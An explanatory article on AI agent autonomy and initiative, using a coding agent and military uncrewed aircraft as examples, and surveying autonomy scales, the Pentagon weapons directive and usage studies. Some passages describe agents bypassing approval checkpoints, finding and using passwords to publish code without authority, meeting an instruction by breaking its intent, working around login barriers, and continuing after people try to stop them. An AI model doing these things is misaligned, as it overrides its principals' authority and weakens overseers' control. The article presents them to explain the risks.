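# Machine Autonomy and Initiative, and the Worry That Semi-Independent Machines Could Go Rogue

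## Background: how a machine works beside a person

Some machines pursue a task partly on their own while a person works with them or supervises them. Examples include AI coding agents, which write and test software, and uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside a crewed one. These machines are useful because they take many steps that nobody chose one by one. For the same reason, people worry that such a machine could "go rogue", acting against the wishes of the people it works for and perhaps escaping their control altogether. How far this worry is justified depends a good deal on how the machines work and which parts of the work stay with the person.

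An *agent* is an AI model connected to tools so it can take actions as well as produce text. Its *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The *human partner* is the person who works with the machine on the task and can direct or stop it. One person may be both, but a developer who uses a coding agent at work is usually only the partner, and the employer is the principal.

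### One task through a coding agent

A coding agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text, a word or part of a word at a time. By itself, a language model can only write. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes two layers of software around the model. The *harness* turns the model's output into actions and the outcomes of those actions into new input. The *scaffold* gives the model access to tools and services, such as a memory. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known harnesses. These layers let the system run in a loop of planning, acting and observing the outcome. The study defines an agent by this loop, so a system without one does not count as an agent, however good its model is.

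Suppose a developer at an online shop types, "The checkout shows the wrong total when a customer uses a discount code. Fix it." The harness puts this request in the model's input, along with standing instructions from the agent's maker and a description of each available tool.

The model's first output is usually some reasoning in words, called its *chain of thought*. Here the reasoning might be that one file probably computes the total, so the work should start there. A supervisor can learn a lot from the chain of thought because it often shows where the work is heading before the model acts. But it is still output like the rest, and it may omit things that influenced the next step.

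The model then writes a *tool call*, a short piece of text in a fixed format that names a tool and gives details such as which file to open. The harness, not the model, carries out the call, after checking whether actions of that type need a person's approval. If they don't, it opens the file, adds the contents to the record of the session and runs the model again on the longer record. This time the model outputs a diagnosis (the code applies the discount twice) and a call to edit the faulty line. Another call runs the shop's automatic tests. One test fails, the harness adds the error message to the record, and the model corrects the edit in its next output. A small repair may take a dozen turns of the loop, and a large project many hundreds.

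The loop can stop in several ways. Most often, the model writes a message without a tool call, either to report that the work is finished or to ask a question, and the harness returns control to the developer. The harness can also pause the work at an approval checkpoint, where certain types of action need a person's approval. Publishing the repaired code to the live shop would be a natural place for one. Finally, the developer can interrupt the loop.

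The difference between a question and a checkpoint matters for control. Whether the model asks a question depends on its training and the wording of its input, so a slightly different request might lead the agent to go straight ahead. A checkpoint operates whatever the model writes, provided that the action has to pass through it. An agent with a general-purpose command line can often reach the same result by a path that avoids the checkpoint. Reid and colleagues treat checkpoints as the means of governing an agent's *autonomy*, the degree to which it chooses and carries out actions without human intervention. There are several rival scales for measuring autonomy.

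Developers often run an agent in a *sandbox*, an isolated test computer that holds a copy of the code and has no connection to anything the agent should leave alone. A mistake there damages only the copy. But useful work tends to require some outside access. An agent that installs software needs some internet access, and one that publishes a repair needs an account on the live system. An agent's *permissions* are what its accounts and tools technically allow it to do.

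Reid and colleagues use words from human psychology, such as "plan" and "reasoning", to describe an agent's outputs, without claiming that the agent has understanding or intent. When they write that an agent plans, they mean that it produces outputs people would associate with planning if a human had produced them.

### How training produces an agent

Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model predicts each next piece of text well. The resulting model is fluent and has broad knowledge, but it is a poor agent. According to Reid and colleagues, much of the skill of current agents comes from further training inside the companies that build the models, with techniques such as *reinforcement learning* (training by reward).

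In the kind of training that matters most for coding, the developers collect tasks whose results a program can check. The model makes many attempts at each task, and the program scores every attempt, for instance giving one point if the code passes its tests and none if it fails. The training procedure then adjusts the model's numerical parameters so that the outputs found in high-scoring attempts become more likely. The developers choose the tasks and the scoring rule but don't write the model's strategy, so whatever earns points becomes more common, including methods they did not foresee.

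This procedure suits software unusually well because errors show up quickly and a machine can detect them. Reid and colleagues contrast software with law, where checking an answer requires a qualified practitioner, and with long-range planning, where there is no answer key and early errors compound. If each step of a task succeeds with probability 0.99, and a single failure ruins the whole task, then a task of 100 steps succeeds with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. Real agents do better than this because the loop lets them notice a failed test and try again, but only where something in the environment reveals the failure. Reid and colleagues also list weaknesses that matter for unsupervised work: agents lose track of the task over long sessions, fabricate answers, misstate their confidence, and respond differently to small changes in the wording of a request.

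Even so, according to Reid and colleagues, the stretches of work that people can hand over have grown quickly since late 2024, especially in software. They cite METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and has measured the longest tasks that agents can complete alone four times out of five. METR defines a task's length as the time a human professional would need to do it.

### The same arrangement in the air

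Other machines besides agents built on language models also run in a loop. Reid and colleagues mention self-driving cars and chess engines, and an uncrewed aircraft that flies with a crewed one is another example. The US Air Force is developing such aircraft under its Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme. In outline, the pilot of the crewed aircraft gives an order, such as to fly ahead and search a sector. Software on the uncrewed aircraft converts the order into headings and speeds, reads the sensors, corrects the course and reports what it detects. The pilot does not steer it, just as the developer does not type the repaired line of code. The pilot still chooses the task and, if the aircraft carries weapons, decides whom to attack.

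Waiting for a person's answer is harder in flight. A coding agent can sit idle until the developer returns, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and an enemy may jam its radio link to the pilot. Its designers therefore have to decide in advance what it does when no answer comes.

The best-known official vocabulary for this division of labour is in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The department issued the first version in November 2012 and replaced it on 25 January 2023. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a memorandum President Trump signed on 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Trump's AI mandate*, published near the end of the 90 days, treated the update as still to come. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline,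 and the definitions that follow are from the 2023 version.

An *autonomous weapon system*, once switched on, can choose and attack targets with no further action by an operator. An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon also chooses its own targets, but it is designed to let a person stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. A *semi-autonomous* weapon is "intended to only engage" individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

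Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may therefore find and track possible targets, rank the ones an operator has selected, time the shot and steer itself to impact, as long as a person picks the target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Ukraine's drone strikes on Russian airfields in June 2025. Operators chose the final targets on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight path after losing the radio signal and detonate by themselves on impact.

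The boundary is less clear than the definitions suggest. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a whole type of tank. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a swarm of drones sent against a formation that scatters before they arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is doubtful whether a person has selected those targets in any meaningful sense.

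The wording creates a second difficulty, because a single weapon may satisfy both definitions. An autonomous weapon is defined by what the system *can* do, and a semi-autonomous one by what people *intend* it to do. Anduril's Altius drones seem to fit both. Just Security describes them as able to carry out an entire mission alone, yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision on each target. Just Security proposes counting a weapon as autonomous only if it is both able and authorised to choose targets. The directive deals with the overlap through its approval process. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, and a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt only if nobody intends it to operate as an autonomous one in any of its modes.

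The directive does not legally apply to coding agents, because it excludes cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon. Its definitions are still useful as an analogy. When the developer reports a faulty checkout, the developer has selected the target and the agent works out how to reach it. An agent told to look through the shop's code and repair whatever seems wrong is selecting targets for itself.

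The directive requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time frame, an area and other limits that match what its commanders and operators intend. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator before continuing. A well-designed coding agent likewise stops or asks when it cannot finish the job within its limits.

### Instruction, intent, authorisation and permission

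Whether a machine has stayed within its bounds depends on which bounds are meant. People often confuse four kinds: what someone told the machine to do, what its principal wanted, what it had authority to do, and what its permissions allowed.

| | Coding agent | Uncrewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Fix the wrong total at checkout | Search the sector ahead and report any aircraft |
| Intent | Customers pay the right price and the shop keeps running | The pilot learns of threats without alerting the enemy |
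| Authorisation | Edit the code and run the tests, but leave the live shop alone | Fly and use sensors on this side of a border |
| Permission | The agent's account can also change the live customer database | The controls accept any heading, and there is fuel to cross the border |

An agent can follow an instruction and still defeat its purpose. It could stop customers who enter discount codes from seeing wrong totals by making the checkout reject every code. The aircraft could search its sector with a powerful radar that reveals its position to everyone within range. Neither machine would have exceeded its authority or permissions, so a supervisor who checked only for forbidden actions would find nothing wrong.

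Intent and authorisation can differ because more than one person has a say. A developer may want a repair on the live site tonight, while the company's rules require a second engineer to review it first. An agent that publishes the repair at once does what the developer wants but acts without authority from its principal, the company.

The gap between authorisation and permission is often an unintended result of convenience. A developer who starts an agent under a personal account gives it access to everything the account can reach, including a customer database unrelated to the task. The computer enforces only the permissions, so it will run any command they allow, even an unauthorised one, unless someone has built in a check against it. With the Altius drone, the gap is deliberate. According to Just Security, the system's design and operating procedure both keep a person in charge of a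 decision that the drone could technically make alone.

An agent may also have the authority to do a task but lack the access it needs. For example, it may have full authority to publish a repair but not have the password for the live server. It could report the obstacle and wait, or search the company's files for a password that works. If it searched for and used a password, it would be completing an authorised task in a way that nobody had authorised.

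## Autonomy: what it means and how it is graded

An agent that publishes a fix using a password it found acts autonomously, since no person intervenes, but it lacks the authority to do so. Capability, meaning how well a machine performs its tasks, is separate from both autonomy and authority. A simple program that adds up a shop's takings every night has little capability but considerable autonomy. A powerful coding agent has little autonomy if it must wait for approval before every command.

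The relation between autonomy and *agency* is less settled. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat autonomy as one of four components of agency. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat the two as separate. They define agency as the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which grows as an agent gets more tools. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design the agent to operate without its user's involvement. By these definitions, an agent whose only tool is a calculator has low agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised.

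Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, say there is no standard definition of an AI agent. They link the confusion to research by Shome and colleagues, in which some people hesitated to send an agent a request because they could not tell how far it would go in response.

### Self-sufficiency and self-directedness

*The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two senses of the everyday word "autonomous". The first is *self-sufficiency*, the ability to manage without help, as when a person can live independently. The second is *self-directedness*, freedom from outside control, as when a region governs itself.

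NASA's early Mars rovers could do a fair amount by themselves, but a mistake would have been so expensive that a large team of engineers directed them closely. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance, which means giving a machine less freedom than its abilities justify. The opposite error, over-trust, is giving it too much. Designers therefore try to increase ability and freedom together, although even a machine with the right balance causes trouble if the people working with it cannot tell what it is doing or will do next.

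The distinction explains how autonomy can change while the machine stays the same. If the shop stops requiring approval before its coding agent publishes a repair, the agent becomes more self-directed but no more self-sufficient. If a better model helps the agent recover from failed tests more quickly, it becomes more self-sufficient, even if every approval rule stays in place. Both matter to the worry about machines going rogue, because self-direction without self-sufficiency mostly leads to accidents, while self-sufficiency might allow a machine to carry on after people had tried to stop it.

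Self-directedness also affects whom people hold responsible. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave about 160 people in Britain and the United States a fictional story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. In one version the user orders the hacking, in another the user asks only for money and the AI chooses the method, and in the last the AI chooses the goal as well. Participants rated how far each party caused the harm, from 0 to 100. When the user had ordered the hacking, the user averaged 82 and the AI 62. When the AI had chosen the method, the user averaged about 51 and the AI 80. Letting the AI choose the goal too made no significant further difference. Participants were reacting to a short story, not a real loss, but their ratings suggest that people see the choice of means, which coding agents already make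 routinely, as the important step.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which most of these machines are not autonomous. An agent is autonomous only if nobody holds a mandate over it. A mandate is an authorisation to act on someone's behalf, which that person can revoke. A coding agent that works for a developer is therefore "delegated", however long it runs unattended. A program that learns a game by playing against itself is autonomous, though it may be harmless.

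This definition is a poor guide to how much a machine does alone, but it captures whether anyone can still withdraw the machine's authority, which the usual scales leave out. Ferreira separates that power from the power to switch the machine off. A customer may hold the mandate while the vendor runs the computers, so the customer can end the agent's right to act without being able to stop it. If the customer withdrew the mandate, nobody else held one, and the agent kept running, it would then become autonomous in Ferreira's sense without any change in its abilities. Most other writers, and the rest of this account, treat autonomy as a matter of degree.

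### The main scales

The oldest of the well-known scales comes from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's 1978 work on remotely controlled undersea machines. It has ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At level 7 it acts and then always informs the person. At level 8 it informs the person only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

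Suppose the agent that repairs the shop's checkout is allowed to edit and test code freely but needs approval to publish. Its edits are at level 7, because it makes them and the developer sees them afterwards in the record. Publishing is at level 5, so the agent has no single level unless someone decides which action counts.

Sheridan later helped to divide the scale by function. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. Each has its own degree of automation. The checkout agent is high on gathering and analysis, because it opens the files and makes the diagnosis itself, and high on carrying out decisions, because it types the commands. On deciding, it is high for edits but only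 moderate for publication. Parasuraman and colleagues judge a design mainly by its effect on the human operator, including workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill.

Feng and colleagues grade the user's role instead. They imagine an agent with a fixed model, fixed tools and one request, for a report on the use of generative AI in the United States, and they vary only how it works with the person:

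- **Operator (L1).** The user plans and does the research, and the agent helps on demand, for instance by suggesting search terms.
- **Collaborator (L2).** The agent drafts a plan, which the user edits directly. They divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time.
- **Consultant (L3).** The agent leads and regularly seeks advice. The user can comment, pause the work or request changes, but may have no way to take control directly.
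- **Approver (L4).** The agent contacts the user only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve, needs a password or wants to take a consequential action.
- **Observer (L5).** The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch, and nothing else.

The levels differ in how the agent handles an article behind a login page. At L2, it reports the problem and the user decides whether to get the article. At L4, it asks for a password and carries on without the article if it gets none. At L5, it looks for a way past the login page or changes its plan to avoid it. Since nothing else about the agent has changed, Feng and colleagues conclude that developers choose how autonomous an agent is, and that autonomy need not rise with capability.

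The checkout agent fits L4 if we judge it by when it contacts the developer. But the developer can also stop it and finish the edit by hand, which is a feature of L2. The scale combines how often a machine involves a person with what that person can do, and in ordinary coding tools these two criteria give different levels.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profile an agent on four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5, instead of giving it a single grade. The *autonomy* levels, adapted from a scale for self-driving cars, run from A.0, where the system can act only as its principal dictates, to A.5, where it performs all tasks without oversight. *Efficacy* measures how much the agent can change its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter. *Goal complexity* runs from one simple goal to goals the agent generates itself, and *generality* runs from one task to the full range of human cognitive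 work.

They give the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when it has tools, scores of A.3 for autonomy, E.3 for efficacy, GC.4 for goal complexity and G.3 for generality. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, has the same autonomy level but lower scores on the rest (E.1, GC.2 and G.1). A Waymo self-driving car scores higher than Claude on autonomy and efficacy (A.4 and E.4) but lower on generality. The checkout agent resembles Claude with tools and fits the description of A.3, a system that does most tasks alone but needs its principal's input for critical decisions.

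Some newer scales measure something else. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) grades unprompted activity. On its measure of cognitive autonomy, a chatbot that responds only to messages is at level 1, one step above a calculator. The checkout agent would also be at level 1, even though it may take hundreds of steps after a single message.

| Scale | What it grades | Where the checkout agent falls |
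|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Who decides and acts, 1 to 10 | 7 for edits, 5 for publishing |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | Four functions, each from low to high | High, except for the decision to publish |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role, L1 to L5 | L4 or L2 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Four properties, each 0 to 5 | About A.3, E.3, GC.4, G.3 |
| *The Autonomous Agency Scale* | Activity without a prompt | About level 1 |

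Converting one scale into another does not remove the disagreement. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used products and required each to have at least intermediate autonomy. It treats A.3, the fourth-lowest of six levels on one scale, as equivalent to L2, the second-lowest of five on the other. This also equates A.3 with close collaboration, although "input for critical determinations" describes an approver at least as well.

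### A thermostat, an autopilot and an agent that must ask

A thermostat reads the temperature and switches the heating on or off for months without anyone's help. Bradshaw and colleagues credit it with both self-sufficiency and self-directedness within its small task, at least until it loses its calibration. But a household thermostat would fail outdoors in Antarctica, so they conclude that self-sufficiency is always relative to a situation. Calling a machine autonomous is therefore not very informative without naming the task and setting.

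Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme also grades the thermostat oddly. Its autonomy is only A.1, since it performs a single automated task. But it acts directly on the physical world, and their table gives even a minor effect there an efficacy of E.3, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. They describe these values as rough heuristics, and the thermostat is a good reason to treat them that way. Under Ferreira's account, a thermostat would probably not qualify as an agent, because it cannot weigh what matters in a situation.

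A basic aircraft autopilot holds the heading and altitude that the pilot sets. Across the four functions, it gathers information and moves the controls with almost no help, while the pilot makes the important decisions. It fits Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.2 well, since the pilot must stay engaged and be ready to take control. It is harder to place on the user-role scale, because the pilot plans the whole flight, as an operator does, but may spend hours just watching, which is closer to an observer's role.

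When a machine takes over a task, its operators take on the extra task of monitoring it, as Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018) point out in *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement*. A pilot using an autopilot, for example, steers less but has to monitor the autopilot. A scale that counts only the actions a person no longer takes will miss this added work.

The third case is an agent that could finish a job alone but must ask before each step. Feng and colleagues rate its autonomy as low because its developers designed it to involve the user. In Bradshaw's terms, it resembles the rovers, which are self-sufficient but not self-directed. Lassiter and Bent define autonomy as the *capacity* to operate without external guidance, so by their definition the agent has plenty of autonomy that its operators choose not to use. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also define autonomy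 as a capacity, but their levels describe how much the principal stays involved, so the agent ranks low in their table despite having high autonomy by their definition.

The difference between an agent's design and its capacity matters for safety because an agent designed to have little autonomy can become highly autonomous as soon as someone turns off the approval step. An assessor can grade the design to learn what the agent does today, but also needs to grade its capacity to learn what it could do if the restrictions failed.

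Feng and colleagues propose a test, called an *assisted evaluation*, that has the same difficulty. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as L5. If it fails, a person gives simple approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on, until the agent passes. Its level depends on the least help it needed to pass. A weak agent that never asks for anything would need a lot of help, so it would receive a low level even if its developers had built it to run unsupervised. To that extent, the test measures how well an agent can manage without help, even though the underlying definition concerns how the agent was designed to operate.

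### The case against a single number, and the case for one

Bradshaw and colleagues regard it as a myth that one ordered scale can measure a machine's autonomy. They draw on a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The board recommended that the Pentagon abandon its debate over levels because a mission consists of many functions, some running at the same time, and the division of labour between person and machine can differ between functions and change from moment to moment. The checkout agent is a small example, since it is at level 7 for one action and level 5 for another within the same minute.

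They also object that the levels do not always form an order. Suppose one agent does everything without asking but reports each step, while another asks about large steps and conceals small ones. It is hard to say which is more autonomous. They add that levels lead people to treat work as something to divide up, when much of the difficulty lies in working together. Telling an engineer that a shared task should move from level 5 to level 6 gives little guidance on how to improve it.

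*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), which models how AI agents could undermine civilian control, lists five dimensions of autonomy: how long a task lasts, how many kinds of action are available, how open the environment is, how much authority the agent has, and whether it can create other agents. The paper avoids a general autonomy level on the ground that risk comes from combinations of these dimensions, but its scenarios still use five grades. These range from an adviser that relies on a person to carry out every consequential action to a system that can change how other agents receive authority.

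One reason is that rules need thresholds. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that without gradations a regulator would hold very different agents to identical standards, and so overburden harmless agents or neglect dangerous ones. A company with hundreds of agents similarly needs to decide which to examine first, and the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) provides a procedure for this. It rates Feng's L1 and L2 as low risk, L3 and L4 as medium and L5 as high, then combines this rating with scores on twelve other dimensions of risk. But ambiguity about an agent's level can make this rating unreliable. The checkout agent's autonomy counts as low risk if an assessor calls the developer a collaborator, but as medium risk if the assessor chooses "approver" instead.

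A shared scale also makes progress easier to compare. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues for replacing several overlapping scales of autonomy in research with one six-level scale, provided people report capability, reliability and risk separately. That condition answers much of Bradshaw's objection, since the problem arises when readers treat an autonomy level as a summary of everything else.

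Feng and colleagues propose *autonomy certificates*, in which an outside body states the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. A new tool could void the certificate. Even a certified level would be a limited guide to danger. In one of their examples, an L5 agent that earns money on its own may look more dangerous than an L4 agent that cannot, but the risks are similar if the L4 agent needs just one click of approval to do the same. A level is most useful as a description of one function in one configuration, read alongside a list of what the agent's permissions allow.

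### How much autonomy people give agents in practice

The scales describe what an agent may do, but until recently there was little evidence about how much freedom people allow. The most detailed study is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions, which it could follow from start to finish. It also sampled 998,481 individual tool calls from customers who build their own agents on its models. It could see these calls only in isolation, so it could not tell how long those agents ran.

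In Claude Code, the researchers timed each *turn*, the period from when the agent starts working to when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell back somewhat. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that better models were only part of the cause, and that people were also becoming more trusting or more ambitious. Turn length is a rough measure, though, because a faster model can do the same work in less time.

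Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic explains that people stop checking each action in advance and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, so some users may just have taken a while to change the setting. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

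The agent also limited its own autonomy. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. The figures do not measure whether it stopped at the right moments.

Among the sampled tool calls, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for simple ones (87%). Claude made these classifications, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying data. Manual checks suggested that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true rates of involvement are probably lower. All the data came from one company's models, and nearly half the tool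 calls were for software engineering.

The study also supports treating autonomy and risk separately. Claude scored groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 on both. Routine checks of whether a computer system was healthy scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving reactive chemicals around a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. It used a model to list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the person or the agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Claude took about ten actions per user message on average, with about 12 for people who knew their subject well and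 five for novices. The analysis left out sessions that run without a person present, which are a substantial share of use and presumably the most autonomous.

By the summer, approval looked like a weaker form of control than the scales imply. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of requests for permission to take an action. They rejected 39% of Claude's plans, so they were evidently willing to refuse when they had something substantial to judge. Many of the approved actions were no doubt harmless, but a person who approves nearly every request exercises little control. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

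Anthropic responded by making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. In this mode, a second AI system reviews each action and blocks those it classes as dangerous. Claude Code consults the user if this system blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Automatic approval is now a poorer measure of trust than it was in February, because a user can have it without choosing it. The agent is also hard to place on Feng's scale, where the user is the approver. In auto mode, software gives most approvals, and the user may not know there was anything to approve.

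## Initiative: when a machine acts, asks or waits

A machine shows *initiative* when it takes a step that nobody asked for at that moment. This is different from autonomy, which is the ability to work without help or approval. A program that adds up a shop's sales every night runs without help but shows no initiative. An agent that needs approval for every command can still show initiative by suggesting work the developer hadn't thought of. The less often a person has to approve an agent's actions, the more it matters when the agent stops on its own.

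Initiative takes several forms:

| Form | Coding agent repairing the checkout | Uncrewed aircraft searching a sector |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the means | Corrects the function that applies the discount | Picks a height and a search pattern |
| Adding a subgoal | Writes a new test before changing anything | Climbs to improve its radio link |
| Working around an obstacle | Swaps a broken software library for another | Flies around a storm |
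| Starting a task unprompted | Repairs a slow search page as well | Leaves the sector to inspect an unknown aircraft |
| Proposing a goal | Suggests replacing the whole discount system | Suggests searching a different sector |

Choosing how to do a task is a routine part of any agent's work. Setting subgoals is usually harmless too, though each one can take the work further from what the developer had in mind. Workarounds are harder to judge because some obstacles are faults, such as a broken library, while others are there to keep the agent out, as a refused password may be. Proposing a goal is among the safest forms of initiative, though it sounds the most ambitious, because nothing happens until a person agrees.

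The risk also depends on how far the agent goes before a person sees the work. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three depths. An agent can *prepare* material without showing it or changing anything, *suggest* something for review, or *execute* it without further confirmation. An agent that only prepares a draft overnight risks little, even if nobody asked for it, but one carrying out a direct request can do far more damage if one of its steps deletes something.

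According to Ferreira, most current agents are reactive, meaning they act only when a request, an event or a schedule triggers them. A proactive agent must also judge whether anything needs doing, and whether to act, ask, keep watching, wait until later or deliberately do nothing. Ferreira calls this the *activation problem*. Suppose a personal assistant receives three things at once: a critical warning from a system at work, a burst of family messages about a school event, and an alert that its user has not moved for hours. Rather than interrupt three times because it noticed three things, it should probably raise the warning immediately, mention the alert at the next pause and summarise the messages later. If the messages reported that a child was on the way to hospital, they would come first.

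### Leading the conversation and leading the task

Computer scientists were studying these choices long before language models. They called the subject *mixed-initiative interaction*, meaning work in which either the person or the machine can take the lead. *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, a 1999 set of essays, gives the example of AIDE, a program that helped people explore data. AIDE made its own suggestions and also took direction from the user about what to do next.

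*Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions* (Jennifer Chu-Carroll and Michael Brown, 1997) distinguishes between leading a conversation and leading the task being discussed. Suppose a student wants to take a course on language processing and asks an adviser for the instructor's name. If the adviser just gives the name, the student still leads both. If the adviser replies that the student lacks a prerequisite, the adviser has taken over the conversation, but the student still has to work out a new plan. If the adviser also recommends another course, the adviser has taken over the task as well.

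Chu-Carroll and Brown labelled 1,042 turns of conversation in which a manager and a planning "system" worked out how to move goods by rail. In about 27% of turns, one party led the conversation and the other led the task. In nearly all of these, the system led the conversation, for example by pointing out that a track was in use, while the manager led the task. The system led the task in only about 4% of all turns. The labels are somewhat uncertain because three people who labelled a sample agreed only moderately on who led the task.

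A coding agent that asks which of two repairs the developer prefers takes the lead in the conversation but leaves the developer in charge of the task. If it picks a repair and carries on, it takes the lead in the task. Chu-Carroll and Brown assumed that whoever takes over the task also takes over the conversation, because proposing an action means saying something. That was reasonable for machines that could only talk, but an agent with tools can change the direction of the work without telling anyone, and the developer may find out only from the record.

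### A rule for acting under uncertainty

The best-known rule for choosing between acting, asking and waiting comes from Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, illustrated it with LookOut, a program that read each email its user opened and estimated how likely the user was to want to schedule something. Depending on that estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked whether the user wanted an appointment, or opened the calendar and filled one in.

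The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value for the user. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action, and suppose the outcomes have these values:

| | User wants the action | User does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | −20 |
| Ask | 9 | −1 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |

Asking is worth slightly less than acting when the user wants the action, because the question takes time. When the user doesn't want it, a question is a small nuisance and the action is a costly mistake. To get the expected value of each option, we weight its two outcomes by their probabilities:

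- Act: 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 30*p* − 20
- Ask: 9*p* − 1(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 1
- Wait: 0

Asking is worth more than waiting when 10*p* − 1 > 0, which means *p* > 0.1. Acting is worth more than asking when 30*p* − 20 > 10*p* − 1, which means *p* > 0.95. The machine should therefore wait when *p* is below 0.1, ask when it is between 0.1 and 0.95, and act when it is above 0.95. Even at *p* = 0.8, when the user probably wants the action, asking is worth 7 and acting only 4.

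If the loss from a mistake is 2 instead of 20, the value of acting becomes 12*p* − 2, and acting is best when *p* is above 0.5. In general, if the loss is *C* and the other values stay the same, the machine should act without asking only when *p* is above 1 − 1/*C*. So a machine that is equally sure of what its user wants in two cases may be right to act without asking in only one of them.

The values also change with circumstances. Horvitz points out that the threshold for acting rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted interruption does more harm then, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help is worse. LookOut also waited longer to offer help after the user opened a long message, because people took longer to be ready for it. When it could not work out the date of a meeting, it showed the relevant week instead of guessing a day. Horvitz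 recommends "doing less" like this under uncertainty because it leaves the user less to undo.

A machine doesn't have to calculate expected values to follow the rule. LookOut's users could set the two thresholds directly, and a designer can do the same. *PRISM* (2026) builds on the idea with a system that offers help only when its confidence that the user will accept exceeds a threshold. That threshold depends on how likely the user is to need help and how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed chance to help. The system produced fewer false alarms than simpler designs while catching the same share of cases where help was useful. Ordinary coding agents have no explicit step like this, so Horvitz's rule is better as a standard for judging them than as a description of how they work.

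### What the rule leaves out

LookOut's mistakes were easy to reverse, since a user could close an unwanted calendar window. Irreversible harm is much harder to fit into the rule. If the harm from a mistake is set at 20,000, the threshold for acting rises to 0.99995, and no present-day agent can estimate its user's wishes that precisely. The designers also have to choose that figure. If they set it at 20 because they never imagined the worst outcome, the machine will act far too readily even while following the rule perfectly.

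The values in the table also reflect only the user's preferences. A developer might accept a small chance of losing a day's bookings to get a repair done tonight, but the customers who made those bookings might not. A designer could include the customers' losses in the harm a mistake would do, provided that somebody knows who the customers are and what they stand to lose.

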